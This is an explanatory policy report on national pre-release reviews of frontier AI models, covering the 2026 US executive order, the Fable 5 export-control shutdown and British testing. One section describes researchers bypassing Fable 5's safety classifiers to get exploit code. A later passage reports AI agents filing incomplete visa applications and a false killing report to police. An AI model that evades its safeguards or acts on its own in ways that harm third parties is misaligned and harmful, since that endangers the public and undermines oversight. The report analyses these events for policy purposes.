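# Regulatory fragmentation and the national review of frontier AI models

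## The argument that national reviews could split frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the recent examples come from three American series: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Laws define frontier models differently, some by the amount of computation used in training and others by training cost or the developer's revenue.

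The United States and Britain test some frontier AI models before the public can use them, the European Union places duties on developers, and China registers public AI services. Some of this activity is pre-deployment review, in which a government examines a model, or has it examined, before its public release. A review regime consists of the body that examines models and its legal powers, tests and deadlines. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes government control over release as a new constraint on frontier AI, in addition to chips, data and engineering talent.

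The worry about fragmentation starts with a company that finishes a model and gives it to its own government, which takes a month to test it. A dozen other governments then ask to test it too, with different tests and different definitions of what is dangerous. The company has to decide whether to delay release until every review is finished, leave out some countries, release a weaker version in others, or work in a country with less scrutiny.

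Marta Granados Hernández made this argument most directly in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). If every government develops competing standards, she wrote, companies could face "a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) looks at AI rules of every kind and says that firms no longer know which frameworks and standards to follow. An opinion piece in the Observer compared the American, European and British approaches and found "no unified compliance target" among them. Granados Hernández holds a Google policy fellowship, and Google.org paid for the report by Faveri and colleagues. These ties to Google are no reason to dismiss the concern, but the CEPA and Observer articles both base their case on a comparison of the rules, and neither names a model that a developer withheld because two countries'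 reviews conflicted.

### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A leading country adopts a review of frontier models.
2. Other countries copy it.
3. The copies differ from the original and from one another.
4. One model, released in one way, cannot meet all the resulting requirements.
5. Developers respond by delaying the model, withholding it from some countries, altering it for others, or moving their work.

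The premise that a leading country will adopt a review is close to settled, because the United States now has both a legal instrument and models that have gone through it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to thirty days of access before release. Within weeks, according to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, his administration had used the arrangement to shape the release terms of two leading models. The premise would weaken if developers stopped taking part, as the voluntary scheme allows, but the scheme may not stay voluntary. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review body whose process would later become a condition of deployment in the United States.

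Copying is harder to establish, because two countries that face the same alarming model can arrive at similar laws separately. Better evidence would be wording or thresholds that match those of an earlier measure, or drafters who name their source. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that American state bills drew their thresholds for training computation from an executive order by President Biden. His successor revoked the order in January 2025, but the idea remained in use. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices under its own frontier law to have consequences around the world. European rules can also spread through what scholars call the Brussels effect, which the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes as companies applying EU standards everywhere or other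 lawmakers imitating them. The premise would fail if most countries adopted nothing or simply accepted American findings.

CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that they share four duties: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. They differ on which companies and models they cover, which risks count and how bad a harm must be to qualify as catastrophic. Fragmentation would decrease if the rest of the world signed up to America's system. Hassabis thinks this will happen if America moves alone, according to an Economist article that appeared in the Hindustan Times as *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*.

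The argument depends mainly on the claim that no single model can satisfy every country's reviewers, but its supporters rarely give reasons for that claim. To confirm it, someone would have to name two requirements in force and show that no single version and release plan meets both. If a developer met every country's rules by following the strictest one in each category, that would be evidence against it.

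Assessing how developers respond would require a record of release dates by country, differences between versions, and the reasons for both. The reasons matter because companies also stagger launches when they lack computing capacity or run into privacy law unrelated to model testing. A late launch in one country supports the argument only if evidence ties it to a review, and simultaneous worldwide launches under several active regimes would count against it. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* predicts that mandatory approval in the United States alone would cause delay, uncertainty and weaker investment. The Observer article predicts that companies will choose between regimes according to the kind of uncertainty they can tolerate, so a demanding but fixed law may deter them less than a loose regime in which an agency can intervene overnight.

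A model can also disappear from the market without any copying. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how two of America's most capable models "went dark worldwide" for eighteen days in June 2026 because of an act of the US government. The episode shows how much a review power can disrupt availability, but because only one government acted, it is not evidence that many reviews conflict.

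### Divergence, fragmentation and incompatibility

Writers on this subject tend to use three words interchangeably, but much of the disagreement depends on how the words differ in meaning.

Regulatory divergence means that jurisdictions have different rules on the same matter. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's S.B. 53 and the EU's code of practice vary the deadline with the incident's severity. A developer that always meets the earliest deadline complies with all three. Developers can handle audit rules the same way. Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California requires only that a developer disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, so a company that hires an auditor for Illinois can easily comply by disclosing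 that.

Regulatory fragmentation means that many authorities rule on the same product without a common procedure or recognition of each other's findings. It can exist even where the rules match. Four governments could run an identical test on the same model under four separate laws, each ignoring the others' results. The developer would spend extra staff time on the repeated tests and perhaps face delays, but one model would pass everywhere. Mutual recognition, an agreement under which one authority accepts another's tests or decisions in place of its own, addresses this duplication.

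Requirements are incompatible when one version of a model, released in one way, cannot satisfy all of them. Suppose one government forbids a developer to reveal the results of a classified test, and another refuses entry to any model whose developer has not handed over every test result. The developer could not meet both requirements. A milder case has already occurred. The US government asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, although several of them had agreed to give the institute that access. Those developers could not honour both the agreement and the request, but no statute backed the request, so the conflict was between expectations rather than laws. Washington had dropped the request by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a report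 in the Telegraph.

Most of the differences that CSIS lists seem to be plain divergence, meaning that the rules differ but a developer can still comply with all of them. European rules cover more models and more risks than those of any American state, so a developer that prepares for the European rules has done most of the work of complying with the state ones. That preparation is expensive, and may be too expensive for a small company.

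### What a reviewer can do, and to whom

Review regimes also differ in what the reviewer may do with a model. Four powers are worth keeping apart.

The weakest power is the right to be informed. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no US federal law requires developers to tell the government about incidents or dangerous capabilities. Disclosure duties like California's add paperwork but don't let officials stop a launch.

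A government with the power to test can examine the model itself. Britain's institute does this, but the CEPA article notes that it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, does not regard review without consequences as meaningful oversight. However, an extra reviewer can do less harm to developers if it cannot impose decisions.

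Governments can delay a model's release without any statutory power to do so, so counting only their formal powers underestimates what they can do. OpenAI began the launch of GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to. On 8 July 2026, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the green light for a broad launch. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* puts the restricted period at two weeks. The Center for American Progress interprets this sequence as government approval in practice.

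Finally, the fragmentation argument depends on governments being able to delay or refuse a model's release. Even two governments with the power to refuse could divide the market if they applied different standards, while twenty with only a right to receive reports would be a nuisance. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that a model that fails a mandatory review should not reach the public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* contends that the June shutdown had already created a licensing regime, because the government showed that it could force a model off the market.

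The effect of a refusal also depends on which government makes it. The government of the country where a developer is based, its home government, can act on the company itself, so its refusal can remove a model from every country. A host government governs a country where the company only offers the model. Its leverage comes from access to that market, and its refusal removes the model from that country alone. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. American developers have built every model at the top of that index since 2023, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. By that measure, the US government is the only home government for the most capable models, and every other government is a host.

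Host countries could have more influence if they acted together. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, along with EU members, to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. This would involve many countries in review, but if the group agreed on one procedure, it would add one reviewer rather than dozens.

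How a developer can avoid a rule depends on what triggers it. A market-access rule applies when someone offers a model in a territory, wherever it was trained. A development rule applies to training or internal use inside the territory. An article in Lawfare proposed both, with one licence to train a frontier model and another to deploy it, on the ground that thieves could steal a model from a badly secured computing cluster before any launch. A company can avoid a market-access rule by not offering its model in the country. It can avoid a development rule only by training elsewhere, and it would still face market-access rules wherever it wants customers. People who argue that national reviews could split frontier AI tend to mention withholding and relocation together, but the two are responses to different kinds of rules.

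### Two illustrative calculations

The figures in this part are assumptions that make the arithmetic easy to follow. They do not forecast how any government will behave.

Suppose four governments each need 30 days to review a model, the upper limit of the American window. The developer waits 30 days if it gives the model to all four on the same day, but 120 days if each government starts only after the previous one has finished.

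The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported in mid-2026 that the lead on Epoch AI's index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for 49 days. Parallel reviews would take up about three-fifths of that period, while sequential reviews would last nearly two and a half times as long as the period itself. Epoch AI's table dates OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro to 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored more than three points higher, to 23 April, also a gap of 49 days.

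A model still has customers after it loses the top position. If every competitor waits equally long, their order stays the same and the delay mainly hurts users, who get each model later. A developer loses ground only to rivals that avoid the wait. Developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, are the most likely to do so. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, so a 120-day wait could erase the whole lead if open-weight developers faced no wait of their own. A company can also reduce the delay by launching in each country as soon as that country's reviewer finishes. The four markets would then wait 30, 60, 90 and 120 days, an average of 75, unless the home government finished last and barred release abroad until then.

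Each review may take longer than 30 days. Castro notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. Aircraft are an extreme comparison, but the longer each review takes, the more it matters whether governments review a model simultaneously or in sequence. Four 90-day reviews would take 90 days if they ran simultaneously and almost a year if they ran in sequence.

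For the second calculation, suppose ten governments each refuse 5% of the models they review. If their decisions are independent, about 60% of models pass all ten reviews (0.95^10). If all ten governments always refuse the same models, 95% pass. The governments are equally strict in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much their refusals overlap.

Real reviewers fall somewhere between these figures. Their decisions overlap because they look at the same model and worry about many of the same risks. Every American state bill in the CSIS comparison covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. Methods also spread, since Britain's institute publishes its testing platform, Inspect, for others to use. But reviewers' concerns also differ. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, and governments have strategic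 interests that laboratory tests don't measure. If about half of each reviewer's refusals came from flaws that all ten recognised and the rest from concerns of its own, roughly 75% of models would clear every review.

The 60% figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts only the models available in all ten countries. Each country still gets 95% of the models. The calculation also treats a refusal as final, but a developer can fix a model and resubmit it. According to the CEPA article, the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model. But a fix for one reviewer may send the model back to the other nine, and if the reviews are sequential, the whole process could start over.

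### The case for several reviewers

Independent reviews make it harder for a model to win approval from every reviewer, but they also make a dangerous flaw more likely to be found. Suppose a model has such a flaw and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding it. Four independent reviewers would find it about 94% of the time, while four who always reach the same result would find it only 50% of the time. Reviewers who always agree add delay without adding safety, so one country could most easily accept another's result when their reviewers fall into this group.

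There is some evidence that outside reviewers find problems developers miss. The CEPA article reports that the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and governments can bring national-security information that companies lack. But the argument for several national reviews depends on a second government catching what the first one missed, which this evidence does not show. Specialisation makes this plausible, since different AI risks call for different expertise, as the same article observes. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

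Countries may also want protection from different things. American state bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. Better testing could not resolve this difference, because neither side has made a technical error. A common rule based on the American definition would omit harms that European lawmakers chose to cover, and one based on the EU's would make other countries pay for safeguards their legislatures never asked for.

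Another reason for national reviews is that governments do not want to depend on the companies' claims or on classified assessments from Washington, as Granados Hernández observes. The Economist article warns that the United States could one day use its allies' dependence on American AI as leverage. A host government with its own testers has some way to tell a safety judgement from a commercial or strategic one. Granados Hernández shares this concern but still fears a patchwork of national reviews, and she would have governments rely on one respected reviewer in London.

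A single global rule also risks imposing one bad choice on everyone. CSIS calls the American states "laboratories of democracy". California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan dropped that requirement while keeping duties closer to what companies already did. This history is better evidence of which provisions can survive a legislature than of which ones prevent harm. Still, if a treaty had imposed the 2024 version worldwide, or a rule that required no testing, there would have been no jurisdiction with a different rule to compare it with.

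## The American pre-release review and the June 2026 shutdown

The US government had been testing frontier models for nearly two years when President Trump signed an order on the subject. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does the testing. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

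Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a developer gives CAISI a model before public release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want that version because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be capable of fulfilling it. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and testing can be done in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI cannot block a model's release, since the announcement mentions voluntary product improvements but no such power.

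Anthropic's Mythos made that arrangement look inadequate. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that Anthropic kept it from the public and shared it only with selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, noted that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the classified information or advanced cyber skills to assess such a model. He also cited press reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British government's institute, yet the administration did not examine the expansion of OpenAI's access programme in the same way. Officials were deciding case by case who could use a frontier model before they had a framework for doing so.

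### How 90 days became 30

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026, and technology executives were travelling to Washington for the ceremony. The draft invited developers to give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand and told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

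Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, according to Kahn. Other technology companies pressed for a shorter window of 14 days, according to earlier press reports cited in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the whole design, telling Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

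Accounts conflict over who else intervened. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg joined Sacks in persuading the White House to drop the order. Musk denied it and wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's conversation.

Some of Trump's own allies pressed for a stronger regime than the one he had just rejected. Steve Bannon, a former adviser, was among more than 60 Trump supporters who signed a letter asking for the government to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and so has a stake in the result, published a poll in which 87% of Republican voters favoured a government power to block models that threaten national security.

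Agencies also competed to run the review. The Commerce Department wanted to keep CAISI in the lead, the intelligence agencies wanted the responsibility themselves, and the Treasury Secretary was running much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for medicines, and the White House chief of staff rebuked him in public.

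Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable changes from the May draft: the window was cut from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the chain of consultation. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the two versions practically the same. Sacks had won a shorter window, but the revised order kept the features he had warned about.

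One objection to the draft order was that companies did not know whether giving Washington a model for 90 days would prevent them from sharing it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests, an industry source told Axios (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). The signed order shortens the period but does not resolve this uncertainty.

### The steps in Executive Order 14409

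The order's text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government computer systems. The review of models takes up one section, which gave officials 60 days to build a process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's advanced cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it passes the threshold.
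3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of letting defenders of critical infrastructure use the model early.

The 30-day window covers the time before release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. A developer that used the full window and then spent two weeks with partners would launch on day 44. The 30 days are therefore the length of the government's first look, and using them to add up delays from several national reviews can understate the wait for a public launch.

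Coverage depends on cyber capability alone. A model that was unusually helpful for making a biological weapon but ordinary at hacking would fall outside the definition. American state laws and the European rules address a wider range of dangers, so a model exempt from the federal review could still be covered in the EU.

A developer also cannot tell from public documents whether its model is covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised companies whose models have significant cyber capabilities to expect to have to ask the government, because the benchmark is classified. It also noted that the order does not define "trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for defining a covered model. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does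 not require them to publish the benchmark, the threshold or the finished framework.

Under the section's final clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only what officials can do on the basis of that section and does not guarantee that no such requirement will exist. A later provision preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department kept all its powers over exports. Under another provision, the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not sue to enforce the no-licence clause.

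### Eighteen days of controls, nineteen without access

Commerce used those powers ten days later. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both had the same underlying model but different safeguards. Those in Fable 5 included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5.

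Researchers at Amazon got past some of Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it must not give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report on the letter, said that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

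The ban applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Under the export regulations, the term "foreign national" excludes lawful residents as well as citizens. Americans could keep using both models, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order took effect at once, and *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, put the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

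Published accounts give the length of the shutdown as 18 or 19 days. Both are right, because they measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and disables both models |
| 26 June | Commerce allows a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
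| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. The public was without Fable 5 for 19 days because Anthropic brought it back the day after the controls ended. Approved organisations got permission to use Mythos 5 after 14 days.

### Two accounts of the danger

The administration says that Amazon raised a serious concern and Anthropic did not respond to it seriously. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* the government's position that the bypass gave Fable 5 Mythos-level capabilities. On that view, the letter stopped a restricted cyber tool from reaching the public under another name.

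Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day of the letter, it said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that exposed minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested the technique on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

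The tests come from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and the government has not published an assessment to compare them with. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI did not make that statement itself. If accurate, it would be awkward for the administration, because CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls.

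Fable 5 had also been reviewed in the weeks before launch, when Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's institute and private organisations, which together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour. Three days after the launch, the government still imposed the controls because of a report from another company, so a developer cannot treat a completed American review as lasting clearance.

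Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. In a letter of 26 June, which Axios quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls and announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

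By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. One government's intervention thus changed the version that users everywhere got, whatever their own governments thought of the original. Only a home government can easily have that effect. Supporters of the fragmentation argument expect developers to make different versions for different countries instead.

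### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

The legal basis for the ban determines which models the government could withdraw next. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, in which the Commerce Department confidentially tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the regulation cited in the letter fits the ban poorly. The regulation deals with military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the ban covered foreign nationals of every country. The letter also did not say which military-intelligence use the models made possible.

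It is harder to say what Anthropic would have been exporting. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The rule would probably apply if Anthropic gave a foreign engineer the model's weights (its trained parameters), but a customer who only asks the model questions never receives them. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

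The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal the technology behind it. In a process called distillation, a rival trains its own system on a model's replies to huge numbers of questions, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can do this with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule exempts the version that runs. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat one.

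Opinions on the directive differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days after the letter, called the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the use of export law as unprecedented. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Members of Congress had written to the department on 18 June to ask whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

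A narrow reading would limit the department's control to model weights and the foreign staff who handle them. If the broad reading holds, the US government can decide by letter, within hours, which foreigners may use any model that an American company runs.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience with GPT-5.6. The White House, citing the model's advanced capabilities, wanted access limited to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI complied until it received approval for a wider release in July, but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

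This was a request, not an export-control order like the one Anthropic had received. It was also an early trial of the partner stage in the June order, while the agencies still had weeks left to design the framework. OpenAI was responding to the request while Fable 5 was offline. According to Axios, OpenAI had called the government's reviews unsustainable by 27 June, three days before Commerce freed Fable 5. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, but they hardly needed to, since the company could see what had happened to its closest competitor.

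### How voluntary the review is

On paper, the administration has a good case that the review is voluntary. Developers may decline to take part, the order sets no penalty for doing so, and the no-licence clause forbids officials to use the framework as a permit system. The administration could add that the Fable 5 letter was unrelated to the framework. The letter concerned a specific bypass, rested on a separate law and ended once the company had dealt with the problem.

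Critics see the separate law as the problem. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer, argues that the White House chose a voluntary framework and then, within ten days, bypassed it and used the fastest and least accountable tool it had. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, but it argued that the standard behind the June letter would halt new releases across the industry if officials applied it to everyone.

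Events in June support the critics' main point, with a qualification. The government can now delay or withdraw a model without using the review framework, so a developer that skips the review is still subject to government control. It also has a strong reason to cooperate, because the officials who might test its next model work alongside those who can take it off the market. Anthropic's commitments after the shutdown are consistent with this. It promised expanded early access for government testers, staff to work beside them and a share of its computing capacity. The company presented these as an extension of earlier cooperation, which had existed for nearly two years, but Lutnick mentioned its commitments in his letter of 26 June when explaining why he was relaxing the controls.

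However, neither case shows the government punishing a refusal. Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5 before launch, and OpenAI did as the White House asked. No company has yet declined the review and released a highly capable model anyway, so it is unclear whether the government would respond with a letter. Until one does, it is fair to say that participation is voluntary and that the developer of a leading American model no longer decides alone whether to release it.

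Cooperation also gives companies less than a formal licence would. A licensed company usually knows what it has to do and what it gets in return. Executive Order 14409 does not promise that the government will leave a model alone once it has completed the 30 days, and Anthropic's experience suggests that companies should not assume it will. Sacks had feared a licensing regime in disguise, but developers may find the arrangement that emerged harder to plan around than an open licensing regime.

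### What other governments can copy

Foreign lawmakers can easily copy the public parts of the American order: an invitation to developers, a time limit, a lead agency, a stage for trusted partners and a clause stating that it creates no licensing requirement. But the benchmark that determines which models are covered, and what level of danger is unacceptable, is classified. Any country that wanted the American system would have to devise its own test and threshold.

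The benchmark's secrecy makes one premise of the fragmentation argument more likely to hold. Governments that can't see the test can't copy it, so their own tests will differ from it even where lawmakers want them to match. Secrecy also makes it harder for a second government to accept the American result, because it would have to trust that result without knowing what was tested. There are good reasons to keep such a benchmark from the public, since a list of the cyber tasks that most worry the NSA would help attackers, but Washington could still share it privately with close allies. Its request that developers withhold new models from British testers suggests that it was disinclined to share for at least part of 2026.

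The shutdown is harder for other governments to copy than the review, because only a developer's home government can cut off a model's users abroad. China could cut off its own developers' foreign customers, as Washington did with Anthropic's. Most other governments could issue a confidential notice with immediate effect, like the June letter, but it could close only their own market.

### What foreign users learned

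The shutdown showed customers outside the United States that an American official could cut off a model they relied on without warning or a published reason. CEPA noted that the ban hurt cyber defenders, whom the June order was supposed to help, and angered Europeans. Customers abroad will also have noticed that American organisations on the approved list regained access first. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about Mythos 5 access for its other Glasswing partners, including the international ones.

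Competitors tried to benefit from the shutdown. Lawfare reported that Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. This marketing shows that sellers expected the shutdown to worry buyers, but not how many customers switched. The alternatives may not have been good enough to replace the model they had lost.

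A future order could fall more heavily on foreigners than this one did. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. If developers respond by building reliable identity checks, the government could bar foreign users without interrupting service at home. It would then face far fewer of the domestic complaints that helped make June's ban politically difficult.

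### The accord, the task force and Congress

The federal government added several measures in the autumn, but by late October none had made the review a legal requirement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the principles "morally binding", but they are voluntary public promises, and breaking them is not illegal.

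The name comes from a change in official vocabulary. On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), its remit includes stronger federal responses to AI incidents under existing authorities. The task force advises the president and has no licensing power.

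Its first confrontation was again with Anthropic. During testing between May and August, the company's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website and sent a false report of a killing to the police in Philadelphia. The White House responded with a statement that every AI company must report security breaches immediately and repair the damage. The Polish broadcaster RMF24, in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, observed that the statement specified no penalties for late reports. In an interview on 17 October, which MeriTalk covered in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton used the visa case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that the October statement had not created an enforceable duty. Companies still have a reason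 to comply, because the government has shown that it can act against a company that displeases it.

Only Congress could settle the matter as Anthropic asked, by passing a statute that says who may block a model and on what grounds. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced with bipartisan support, would instead require technology companies to build a shutdown mechanism into their AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that this would probably cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Even if the bill became law, its central requirement concerns turning a system off after something has gone wrong, which would leave the June order's rules for pre-release review unchanged.

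## Britain's testing institute and the American request to go first

The British government examines many of the same models as CAISI but has less power over the companies that make them. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which dates from the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. The leading American developers have usually done so, but Anthropic did not in September 2026. Within weeks, the press reported that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

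### What AISI receives and what it does with it

AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, the journalist Paul Sandle reported in August 2026. It also tests models after release. By October 2025 it had examined more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs on 8 July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all giving it early access to their recent core models, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this for each model. When an MP asked in January whether AISI had received the latest models from four named companies, Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament.

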